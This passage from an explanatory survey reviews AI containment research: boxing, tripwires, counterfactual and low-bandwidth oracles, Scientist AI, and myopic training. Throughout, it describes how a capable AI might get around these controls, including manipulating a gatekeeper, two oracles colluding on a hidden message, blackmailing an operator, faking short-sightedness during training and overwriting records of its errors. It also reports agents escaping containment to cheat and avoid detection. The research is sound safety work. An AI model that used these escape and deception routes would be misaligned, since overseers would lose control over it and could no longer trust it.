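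Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe one restricted class, ordinary neural networks with a fixed number of layers, which always finish their calculations. If the input has L bits, someone could in principle check the network's answers to all 2ᴸ possible inputs. They suggest about 2⁸⁰ as a tractable limit for an exhaustive check, which a question of only ten eight-bit characters already reaches. Another solution, which needs less computation, is to run a judge program on each answer and replace any answer it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that every answer passes the judge, but someone still has to write a judge that recognizes harm. The guarantee also disappears if developers put the network in a loop that may run forever, as they might when they turn a language model into an agent. Melo and colleagues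 would restore it with a counter that forces the whole system to stop.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A sealed computer that never lets anything out meets the first condition without predicting anything, but fails the second. The theorem therefore has no bearing on whether a box fails because a gatekeeper gives in or a metal mesh leaks. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes verifying the layer around an AI instead of the AI itself, which avoids having to judge arbitrary programs but leaves persuasion through permitted text to other safeguards.

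The theorem gives no reason to prefer motivation selection either. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's argument to any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. Melo and colleagues use his result to show that no procedure can decide, for every possible AI, whether its outputs will always meet a given standard of alignment. If this were a reason to abandon boxing, it would be an equally good reason to abandon trying to give an AI the right goals.

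Pérez-Acle's result is fairly favorable to tripwires. He proves that watching will eventually catch every program that opens the safe, although no checkable set of rules can clear every program that never opens it. A monitor that blocks the action as the program attempts it does not have to predict anything. However, opening the safe is a precisely specified event. A monitor for "harming people" would also need a way to recognize harm before it was too late.

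A time limit also helps, because a guard can run the program in isolation for the permitted number of steps and see what it does. Pérez-Acle shows that a guard that is always right cannot do much better than this, because a program could run the guard's check on itself and then do the opposite of what the check predicts. This result supports short runs and frequent resets, but it doesn't directly support myopia, because a system with only short-term goals might still run indefinitely.

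The guard could also accept only programs of a simple, recognizably safe kind. In Pérez-Acle's count of very small machines, a rule that rejected any machine containing the forbidden instruction never approved an unsafe one, but it approved only 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about losses. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) groups boxing with planning over a limited horizon, a form of myopia, but argues for accepting the losses, calling such measures "mandatory structural sacrifices rather than temporary patches".

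Hard cases seem to be rare unless someone constructs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% of those he could classify were unsafe. He caught all the unsafe ones by watching each program for 128 steps. This result is reassuring about accidents, but much less so about a hostile superintelligence, which would have a reason to look for hard cases.

### Recollections from the forums

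When companies began connecting language models to the web in the early 2020s, some people in online discussions of AI safety asked why nobody had tried harder to stop them. One asked why the field had given up on boxing just because it would not hold a superintelligence, and compared boxing to handicapping the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish would beat this person a hundred times in a row when it played without its queen, but it usually lost when it also played without its rooks. Closing the easy routes out of a box might likewise determine whether people got a warning.

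Another participant replied that after Yudkowsky won his role-playing games, people mostly stopped talking about boxes, and nobody urged laboratories such as OpenAI or DeepMind to use them. The participant said the laboratories therefore felt no pressure from the safety community to contain their systems, even when giving them web access, and wished people had pressed the laboratories to stop such experiments or at least publish their security measures.

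These are participants' recollections, and this participant warned that they were relying on memory and were fairly new to the community. Their account also omits Yudkowsky's two later defeats. A third person disputed its conclusion, saying most people agreed that a box would not hold an improving AI for long, but not that boxing was pointless in the meantime. They thought boxing might gain months or even years, and that keeping AI systems off the internet seemed reasonable.

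The complaint returned in 2023, after Microsoft released its new Bing and OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT. One participant told the story as a joke in which Yudkowsky warns of disaster, optimists suggest boxing the AI, and he explains convincingly why that won't work. The joke ends twenty years later, when the optimists agree with him and don't bother with a box, which surprises people who worry about safety. The participant thought a strong campaign for boxing might have delayed these products by a year or two, but admitted that nobody could know.

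Another participant recalled proposing to train an AI on data that contained nothing about humans or computers, and to test it in a sandbox. Its makers could sell the games or art it produced, after checking them, and let researchers study it safely. People who worried about AGI replied that this would not work at extremely superhuman levels of intelligence. According to the participant, some of them thought a few months later that it sounded reasonable compared with what companies were actually doing. This is the clearest account in these discussions of people dismissing stunting and boxing together, and they did so because of how capable the future system would be rather than because a gatekeeper might give in.

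Yudkowsky recommended a box as a backstop, and Russell's 2019 proposal specified an oracle with no internet access, so the claim that nobody asked for containment is too strong. But Yudkowsky's advice was easy to miss beside his arguments against relying on boxes, and Russell's proposal applied only if people knew that superintelligence was about a decade away. A laboratory releasing a chatbot could have read both without concluding that it should keep the chatbot offline.

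### Other explanations for neglect

If people did neglect these methods, they may have mistakenly extended the objections to boxing, but each method also faced objections of its own. Danaher's summary gives one reason to doubt stunting and another to doubt tripwires, and neither reason applies to the other method. These objections were mostly brief arguments about systems that did not exist. They could explain why someone chose not to rely on a particular method, but not why anyone would have decided against testing it on weaker systems.

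The focus on superintelligence explains more. A box, a tripwire and withheld knowledge might each fail against a vastly superior mind for different reasons, so someone concerned only with such a mind could dismiss all three without confusing them. Alfonseca and colleagues rejected restricted programs because Bostrom was interested in much more general machines. Everitt and colleagues, who also considered more limited AGIs, still saw a use for boxing. If this explanation is right, interest in the methods should return when researchers turn to systems that people can build.

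Searching for the old names can also lead to overestimating the neglect. In 2018, Everitt and colleagues spent several pages on the problem of specifying an AI's goals and only a few short paragraphs on boxing, oracles and tripwires, under the heading "Other". Containing an AI was not among the seven groups of problems they found in several research agendas. The closest group was security, which included sandboxes, but these were meant to protect an AGI from attackers.

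Yet the same review describes work close to tripwires under headings other than "Tripwires". Under "Safe learning", it reports a 2017 project that trained a neural network on human examples to recognize catastrophic actions and override them. This prevented every catastrophe in simple environments and a significant fraction in more complex ones. Under "Corrigibility", which concerns whether an AI cooperates with people who want to correct it, the review includes a proposal to test an agent continually on simulated ethical problems so that people can detect misbehavior early.

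Commercial demand best explains why AI systems have not been boxed. Danaher noted in 2014 that some sponsors and developers might not accept the loss of functions that comes with physical containment. Everitt and colleagues report a similar worry from Bostrom and the essayist Gwern, that competing organizations have a strong incentive to turn specialized tools into agents because an AI can help people more when they hand over more tasks to it. One participant in the 2023 discussion likewise expected companies to resist boxing because they wanted the most capable systems possible.

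Customer demand would affect the methods unequally. Web access was the main attraction of ChatGPT's plugins, and boxing would have removed it. Oracles and myopic systems also give up things that customers will pay for. An accurate tripwire does not, and selective stunting need not, since few customers who want an AI to design a catalyst would miss its knowledge of nerve agents. If demand was the main cause, companies should have been much more willing to adopt tripwires and selective stunting than boxes, whatever they thought of the AI-box experiment.

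## Oracles after 2014: restricting what a system may answer

A few theorists kept designing oracles, even though customers may not have wanted them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) accepted almost all of the persuasion objection. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it will manipulate people whenever this serves its goals, and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually get it released. That answer might be a threat, a bribe or a helpful blueprint with a hidden purpose. They also assumed a perfect box, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. Their designs therefore don't address the covert channels that worried Yampolskiy.

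In their model, an oracle answers a question by choosing one output from o₁, o₂, … oₙ and e, where e is the answer that leads to its release. Escape brings the highest possible reward, so an intelligent oracle always chooses e. Designers can respond by arranging the rewards so that choosing e no longer benefits the oracle, or by removing e from the list.

### The counterfactual oracle

If a designer always shut an oracle down with no reward before anyone read its answer, the oracle would have no reason to manipulate its readers, but also no reason to answer well. The counterfactual oracle adds a rare, random exception called an erasure, in which nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores the answer and later rewards the oracle for how accurately it predicted what happened. In all other cases, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before people read its answer.

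The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity that people asked about, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, a way of grading forecasts under which the forecaster does best on average by reporting the value it really expects. A simple one is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. Since only erasures pay, the oracle's best answer is the value of F it expects in a world where nobody reads the answer. In that world the answer has no readers to influence, so it cannot change F.

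Suppose the chemical company asks what yield a new catalyst will give in next month's trial, and sets the probability of erasure at 1%. The oracle calculates that yields of 60% and 80% are equally likely. The company scores a forecast as 1,000 minus the squared error in percentage points, and gives zero for anything that isn't a forecast. An answer of 70 is off by 10 either way and scores 900. An answer of 80 scores 800 on average. A message that would persuade a chemist to plug in a network cable scores zero. Multiplied by the 1% chance of erasure, the three scores become 9, 8 and 0. The message would work only if somebody read it, and in that case the oracle has already shut down with a score of zero. If the company cut the probability of erasure to 0.1%, the values would fall to 0.9, 0.8 and 0, and the honest answer would still score highest.

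A low probability of erasure slows the oracle's learning, though, because it learns only from erasures. At 1%, the company would have to ask about 100,000 questions to give it 1,000 graded answers. The company also has to do without the forecast whenever an erasure happens.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 when its published forecast was 6.

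The only forecast for that company that would come true after publication is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would learn to forecast 10.5 and so help bring about that profit. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, the profit the company would have made without a forecast. The actual profit will differ once the forecast is published, but for many purposes 6 is the more useful answer. If the oracle forecasts that the catalyst will release a dangerous amount of poison next month, the company can stop the plant and prevent the release. But in an erasure the company gets no warning, so it still needs its other precautions.

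The design suits questions whose answers a machine can grade without human judgment and within a reasonable time. An oracle can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. An answer about what a material will shed over twenty years would take twenty years to grade. The length of the answer doesn't matter, and the company can ask many questions at once by adding up the scores.

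Putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure is more dangerous. With a 1% chance of erasure, people would read the second answer 99 times out of 100. The first oracle could anticipate this and forecast a world in which people had read a prediction, which the design was supposed to exclude. The company therefore has to wait for the outcome after an erasure.

The guarantee also requires that the oracle cannot influence the random draw or the grading system, and that it cares only about the reward for its current episode. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an oracle that is hostile in the sense that it would deceive anyone for more reward. If training instead produced a system that wanted escape as an end in itself, giving it no reward when people read its answers would not discourage it.

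### The low-bandwidth oracle

The other design removes e from the list. The oracle must choose from a list L of answers that its designers believe are safe. In the extreme case, L contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Armstrong had recommended narrow outputs in 2012. The 2017 paper explains how to reward such an oracle and what goes wrong when people use several.

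People always read this oracle's answer, so they can also judge it themselves. If the company asks which of twenty elements will improve its catalyst most, it can test them all and pay the oracle

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of allowed answers and r is the rank of the chosen one. The best element earns 1, the fifth best 15/19, or about 0.79, and the worst 0. Some questions have no obvious measure of success. To find out which of several research projects deserves money, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's opinion of "better" can be entirely subjective, which the counterfactual oracle's automatic grader could not handle.

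When people read the oracle's answer, its forecast can again become self-fulfilling. If the oracle names a stock, investors may bid up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still best after it answers. The catalyst question meets this condition because naming an element doesn't change its chemistry. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

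Answers that are safe individually may be dangerous when combined. Suppose designers are confident that no five-bit message, of which there are 32, can do harm. The company needs ten bits to identify one of its 1,024 candidate materials, so it asks two oracles for five bits each. If it can't grade either half until it has both, the oracles can cooperate, each supplying half of a dangerous ten-bit message that gets them both released. The company can avoid this by dividing the question into parts it can check separately. It could sort the materials into 32 families of 32, ask the first oracle for the best family, test that answer, reward the oracle and shut it down, and only then ask the second oracle which member of that family to use.

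A single oracle that optimized for its total reward over many questions could do the same thing through a series of individually harmless answers. Both designs therefore need episodic rewards, so that the oracle optimizes only for the reward from its next answer. This restriction is a form of myopia.

The first design gives a superintelligence nothing to gain by persuading its readers, and the second tries to restrict its answers too tightly for it to persuade them. Neither depends on how persuasive the system might be, so both directly answer the objection behind the AI-box experiment, provided that the box holds and the oracle really does pursue its reward for the episode. Except for very short lists of permitted answers, how tight the restriction must be is still a guess.

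### Why tools become agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, argues that a safe oracle is of little use if people keep converting oracles into agents. The essay is the source of the worry about competing organizations in the 2018 survey by Everitt and colleagues. Gwern was answering proposals like Karnofsky's tool AI, in which a person reviews the machine's advice and carries it out.

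Part of the argument is economic. If a human reviewer accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the system's speed. The pressure to remove the reviewer grows as the rest of the process gets faster. Suppose a round of catalyst research takes ten hours, including one hour for a chemist to approve the next experiment. Skipping her approval would save 10% of the time. If the machines then became ten times faster, a round would take 1.9 hours, and skipping her approval would more than double the speed. Gwern adds that reviewers may eventually contribute too little to justify the delay. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, people at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including slips with the mouse, increasingly decided games.

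The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do whatever a tool can, since it can choose only to answer. It can also choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves and reached professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that had never occurred in human games. Similarly, a company that wanted the best forecasts of catalyst performance would want a system that could order the most informative experiment.

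*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering the plans a tool would produce. A tool that looks for the best use of its owner's resources will find that it is one of them, so its best plan may be for the owner to let the tool carry out the plan.

Language models are a good test of these arguments because they began as something close to an oracle. Developers trained them on a fixed collection of text to predict what comes next, and they could only produce text. Gwern says the danger of agent-like behavior in tools seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could imitate agents. By one account, somebody connected that model to a command line within weeks of getting access and tried to make it work autonomously. Web access and plugins followed. By early 2025, the leading companies were focused on systems that plan and act across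 almost all human tasks, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, said companies invest in agents because that is "where they can make the fast buck", according to Fortune (2026). *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also attributes the shift towards agents to business sense and what users want.

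The economic argument has held up well, but the claim about intelligence has a more mixed record. Language models gained much of their ability by predicting static text, without choosing their data or experiments. Some critics of Gwern's essay conclude that tools and agents will specialize, with large predictors supplying most of the intelligence and agents built around them. That arrangement still produces agents, so it is reassuring only if the predictor remains honest when someone uses it.

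### Asking a predictor the right question

Evan Hubinger and colleagues took up that possibility in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They considered a language model that really is a predictor, with no aims of its own, and asked how people could get useful work from it by choosing the conditions for its predictions. The company might supply the title page of an article from 2040, "A stable catalyst for low-temperature ammonia", and let the model predict the rest. But an AI might well write such an article in 2040. If the model predicts that this AI is probably hostile, it may produce the article a hostile AI would write.

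This failure differs from the one Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to prevent, because the predictor gains nothing by it. Even a perfect box and a perfectly honest forecast of the text would not prevent it. The company could ask the model to assume a world in which nobody builds advanced AI, but it would have to describe that world convincingly enough for the model's predictions to reflect the assumption. It could also ask whether the catalyst is stable, instead of what somebody would write about it.

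### Scientist AI

Bengio's proposal centers on that last kind of question. Scientist AI, which Dung and Mai doubted could compete with conventional systems, would contain a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues wanted it to speed up scientific research, to act as a guardrail that checks the proposed actions of other AI systems, and to help people study how to build a safe superintelligence. They did not expect it to replace other precautions. They also present narrowing an agent's knowledge, reducing the scope of its actions and shortening its planning horizon as ways to reduce risk. These correspond to stunting, boxing and myopia.

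Scientist AI also has a version of the counterfactual oracle. To keep its forecasts from influencing the events they describe, people could ask it to predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. This avoids having to erase answers, but nobody can observe that imaginary world to check the forecast. When an answer is actually erased, as occasionally happens with the counterfactual oracle, a grader can compare the forecast with the result.

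In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to build the system. Fortune (2025) reported that the system would give the probability that an answer is correct instead of a definitive answer. In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presented the detailed safety argument, setting out requirements for training the part that makes the predictions.

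Training would start by relabeling the data. If a supplier writes that its material sheds nothing harmful, the system records that the supplier said so on a certain date. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs count as facts about the material. The predictor then has to explain the supplier's statement, and one explanation it must always consider is that the statement is true. Suppose that 10% of similar materials shed poison, that suppliers of safe materials deny shedding 95% of the time, and that suppliers of poisonous ones deny it 80% of the time. After a denial, the probability of poison is

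0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.086

or about 8.6%. The denial is weak evidence, and the answer reflects that. A system that had learned to imitate its sources might simply repeat that the material is safe.

With many sources, the target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that each statement is true given the starting assumptions and all the recorded data. Training may adjust the predictor only to bring it closer to this target. Developers must not reward it for what happens after they release its answers, or choose between versions by how well their published forecasts turned out. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. Developers may add later events to the dataset for a new training run. Earlier predictors will have influenced some of those events, but no run rewards a predictor for that influence.

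They write that previous work mostly tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed, whereas they want to "train the AI within the box" so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. If they succeed, there will be no hostile AI to persuade the gatekeeper. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed there would be one and tried to remove its motive for persuading the gatekeeper.

### The safety argument and its limits

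Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It then compares the two probabilities in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing an answer would raise the chance of a poisoning from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise from −6.91 to −4.60, a difference of 2.31. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would withhold the answer.

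The same predictor supplies the answer and the estimate of harm, so one that consistently underestimated harm could get dangerous answers past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the chance that training produces such a predictor. They sort all possible predictors into bands by how far they are from the target. Then, at every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied the share by at most a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a hundred million, the bound would be one in ten.

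The proof takes only a few lines, and the difficult part is showing that C and R are small. The paper gives reasons to expect this but no measurements. A predictor could cause a disaster that needs many steps only if it underestimated the danger in many separate answers and those errors fit together. Few possible patterns of error do that, and training doesn't reward finding them. This argument is persuasive for elaborate plots, but less so where a single false assumption produces many errors in the same direction. For example, a predictor that wrongly treated a whole family of compounds as harmless would rate every dangerous use of them as safe. Training would tend to correct that assumption because it makes the predictor less accurate, but only if some of the data contradicted it.

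Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not cover isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile prompts, or several predictors interacting. The paper states what the relabeling must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it. It also does not settle whether the predictor might hold beliefs that it cannot put into words. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, nevertheless says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be right within the theory, since the honest answer is also the target of training, but it does not follow that a Scientist AI would be as capable as a conventional system that cost the same to train.

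Rob Wiblin raised that doubt when he interviewed Bengio for a podcast in April 2026, saying that if the approach produced more capable systems, companies should already be investing in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that companies were too absorbed in short-term competition to try a different approach. Other critics expect the method to be less sound in practice than in theory, or to arrive too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier model would cost billions. It planned to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also planned to adapt existing models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantee.

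The most immediate use is as a guardrail on agents that other people will build. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio described recent cases in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had tried to avoid detection. A monitor would only need to predict the harm from such a system's proposed action, because ordinary code could then block it. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and recommends supplementing the predictor's assessment with other, partly independent controls.

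Bengio has also responded more directly to the demand for agents, telling Wiblin that an honest predictor could choose actions if asked how likely each one was to achieve a user's goal safely. He believes he can extend the same kind of guarantee to an agent built this way. The proof in the 2026 paper does not cover the safety of agents built on the predictor, and LawZero describes them as a direction of its current research.

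## Myopia after 2014: training for short horizons

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles need a system that optimizes only for the reward for its present answer. In 2012 that idea was one item on a list, in the form of a high discount rate, and in 2014 it was one feature of Bostrom's reward tokens. Also in 2014, the researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which learn from people's opinions of their actions rather than from the results. By 2019 myopia had become a research subject of its own, with a formal proof and a long online debate, and experiments followed soon after.

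Much of that work concerns the difference between a myopic objective, which scores behavior without counting later consequences, and a myopic system, which chooses its actions without considering them. Suppose the chemical company trains its catalyst system in one-hour runs and scores only the yield in that hour. Training might produce a system that aims for a high yield in the current hour, or one that aims for high yields indefinitely and has learned that a high yield each hour keeps it in use. Both would earn the same score until they had an opportunity to lower one hour's yield in order to raise a later hour's.

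The objective can also be short-sighted in more than one way. The discounted return multiplies a reward by γ once for each step of delay, so later rewards shrink gradually. For example, screening known materials might earn 3 points now, while building a new test rig earns nothing for three steps and 10 points on the fourth. The rig is worth 10γ³ points, so training favors the rig when γ is 0.9 (7.29 points) and screening when γ is 0.5 (1.25 points). The preference changes at a γ of about 0.67. But a large enough reward can outweigh any discount unless γ is zero. If the rig earned 1,000 points, it would be worth 125 even with γ at 0.5.

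A cutoff avoids this. An objective that counts three steps in full and ignores later ones gives the rig no value, however much it would eventually earn. Farquhar and colleagues note, however, that the cutoff moves forward with the system. At its second step the system will count the fourth, so what it expects to do at that second step can still affect its first choice.

### A sealed room and a short episode

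*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a cutoff with a box. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again.

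The agent maximizes its total reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then its rewards for the episode are fixed. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent is earning 0.8 points a step. If it talked the operator into leaving after step 40, it would lose 48 points and gain nothing from whatever she did outside. Unlike the AI in Yudkowsky's games, which wins if the gatekeeper lets it out, this agent loses reward if the operator leaves early. Its safety therefore doesn't depend on the operator being hard to persuade. Cohen and colleagues say she is there because some tasks need a human judge, not as a safety measure.

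The room and the short episode are stronger together than either precaution alone. An agent with a one-day episode but no room could get someone to break into the reward system early in the day, then collect perfect scores until the episode ended. The room takes away that opportunity, but an agent inside it would have reason to work toward getting out if the episode had no cutoff. Because the two precautions depend on each other, they are not independent backups. If the room leaked, the agent could again benefit from outside events while rewards were still coming in.

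The proof is harder than it seems from this argument, because the agent has to learn how its world works. It starts by assigning a probability to each model in a huge collection of world models, and plans each episode using the model its experience has made most probable. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, but does so less often as the agent has less to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

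An agent can't tell from experience alone whether its reward is the number the operator types or whatever number ends up in a particular memory cell of the computer. Both theories make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the cell. An agent that believed its reward was the number in the cell might trick the operator into starting a process that would overwrite the cell after she left.

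To make the agent favor the first theory, Cohen and colleagues give each model a starting weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs for predicting events during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Memory used between episodes costs nothing. A model of the room alone can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to keep track of those events during the episode. If that takes 20 more memory cells, a β of 0.5 makes the second model about a million times less probable at the start.

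The safety result rests on several assumptions:

- The true environment and the mentor's way of acting are among the possibilities the agent considers. This makes the agent impossible to build in practice, since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.
- Any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the world.
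- Nobody tampers with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is shut.

Given these assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The memory assumption is the least familiar. Cohen and colleagues support it with data from a public leaderboard for game-playing agents, where the better agents used more memory in larger environments. These data fit the general idea but are little evidence about the particular models the proof has to exclude.

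The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, probably long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

An agent that doesn't care about the outside world has no reason to protect it. If the operator rewards convincing catalyst designs, the agent will learn to produce them, and a poison that appears years later will never affect its score. Cohen and colleagues do not count such deception as a dangerous failure, because people can discover the error and try again. They suggest using the next episode to ask for the best argument against the last proposal. This is reasonable for errors that show up in testing, but less so for a poison that takes twenty years to appear.

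They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward, and it would not mind if the damage happened. They answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing.

### The debate over myopic thinking

Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, wanted the trained system itself to be myopic, which he described as considering only how best to answer the question in front of it. Such an agent would have no reason to deceive its trainers, because the benefits of deception come later. Hubinger's wider plan was to find a property that rules out deception, possibly myopia, and to check a model for that property at every stage of training.

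*Open Problems in Myopia*, which Hubinger co-wrote, gives the example of an agent that imitates a person and places no weight on the future. It would never imitate the person badly now to make later imitation easier. It would be about as safe as the person, except where the imitation was imperfect.

Abram Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, asked why learning so often produces this kind of short-sightedness without anyone intending it. Suppose a network predicts catalyst yields, and a slightly wrong answer today would lead the company to test materials that are easier to predict tomorrow. The network would lose 1 point today and gain 10 tomorrow. But tomorrow's training strengthens whichever parts of the network made the easy prediction, whether or not they contributed to today's wrong answer. If twenty parts share the credit equally, the part that gave the wrong answer loses 1 point and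 gains only half a point. Over time, parts that answer correctly will replace it.

Demski thought that most learning is short-sighted by default, because a learner has to repeat similar situations and get feedback on each. Reinforcement learning is less short-sighted, since it explicitly credits earlier actions for later rewards. This was a considerable change of view, because he had previously expected pressure toward fully far-sighted agents to defeat any attempt to engineer limited ones.

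He also identified an exception, in which a network develops an inner optimizer, a part that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The credit would then go to that one coherent structure instead of spreading among many, and the structure could give short-sighted answers during training while having longer-term aims. Hubinger replied similarly that a fully far-sighted agent can imitate myopia and so survive the training meant to remove such agents.

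Another commenter, Wei Dai, raised a danger that doesn't require a long horizon. Within a single question, a capable predictor might produce text that exploited a flaw in the computer processing its answer, then overwrite the record of its own error. Another participant doubted that training would produce a goal as complicated as controlling a particular memory location, but Dai thought it might with enough training on varied data.

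Richard Ngo questioned the whole approach in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). If an overseer scores each action by its long-term value, an agent has to predict long-term consequences to score well. The training is myopic, but the thinking it teaches is not. Ngo also pointed out that anyone can convert approval into an ordinary reward. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows, the reward

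R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

leads to the same best behavior in ordinary training. Here the maximum is the approval for the best next action, a′. Suppose the overseer gives 8 points for calibrating an instrument, and the best next step would get 10. With γ at 0.9, the converted reward for calibrating is 8 − 9, or −1. An ordinary agent adds the 9 points it expects from the next step, discount included, and gets 8 again.

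Ngo therefore saw too little benefit in myopic training to justify making the overseer's job harder. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, but a myopic trainer has to judge the email at once. Ngo also thought that an overseer who judged actions by their expected outcomes could approve every step of a manipulative plan.

One reader granted that myopic training probably would not produce myopic thinking, but defended it because a small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophic plan worthwhile, while a small mistake in approval rarely does. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game went around in circles collecting points, which a person approving each action would not have allowed. Ngo replied that a person giving rewards could also notice the circling and stop rewarding it. Another critic argued that a dangerous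 plan would need many independent approvals that happened to fit together. Ngo answered that the approvals are not independent, because the overseer bases each one on the same forecast of where the plan leads.

Another reply was that the overseer could avoid forecasts by demonstrating what it would do and scoring the system on how closely the system matched the demonstration. Nobody would judge the effects of the system's actions, so the system would gain nothing by manipulating the overseer's forecasts. But a system trained this way could do little that the overseer could not.

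Ngo and his main critic eventually traced their disagreement to whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. If they can't, myopic training needs an overseer who predicts the future well, and its advantage depends on what happens when those predictions are wrong.

### A short horizon that training undoes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners with myopic objectives leave later gains alone. They were interested in learners that can change the data they will receive, as a news service does when its recommendations change what readers like. In one test, a learner repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

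| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point, so it increases the discounted return when γ is above 0.5. A learner with γ at zero should always defect, which would average −½ a round, although always cooperating would average 0.

Simple learners did defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many of these learners cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner's objective still had γ set to zero, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so population-based training copied them.

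The problem also appeared without any copying. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with γ at zero. The learner observed only its reward and usually repeated its previous move, so most of its data came from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −½. If the previous move matched the current one in three-quarters of the rounds used for each estimate, both actions would have the same estimated value, −¼.

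In a second test, the learner predicted two random numbers with an average of zero, so its best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other completely predictable in the next round. With squared error, such a guess raises the expected error for that number by at least 0.25. Simple learners again did not exploit this, but population-based training often led them to.

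Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy they call context swapping, which rotates the learners through several copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. This nearly eliminated the problem in both small tests, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and the most frequent replacement. It did not work well in a simulated news service. There, population-based training made recommendations more accurate, but also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only in learners with more than 60% accuracy.

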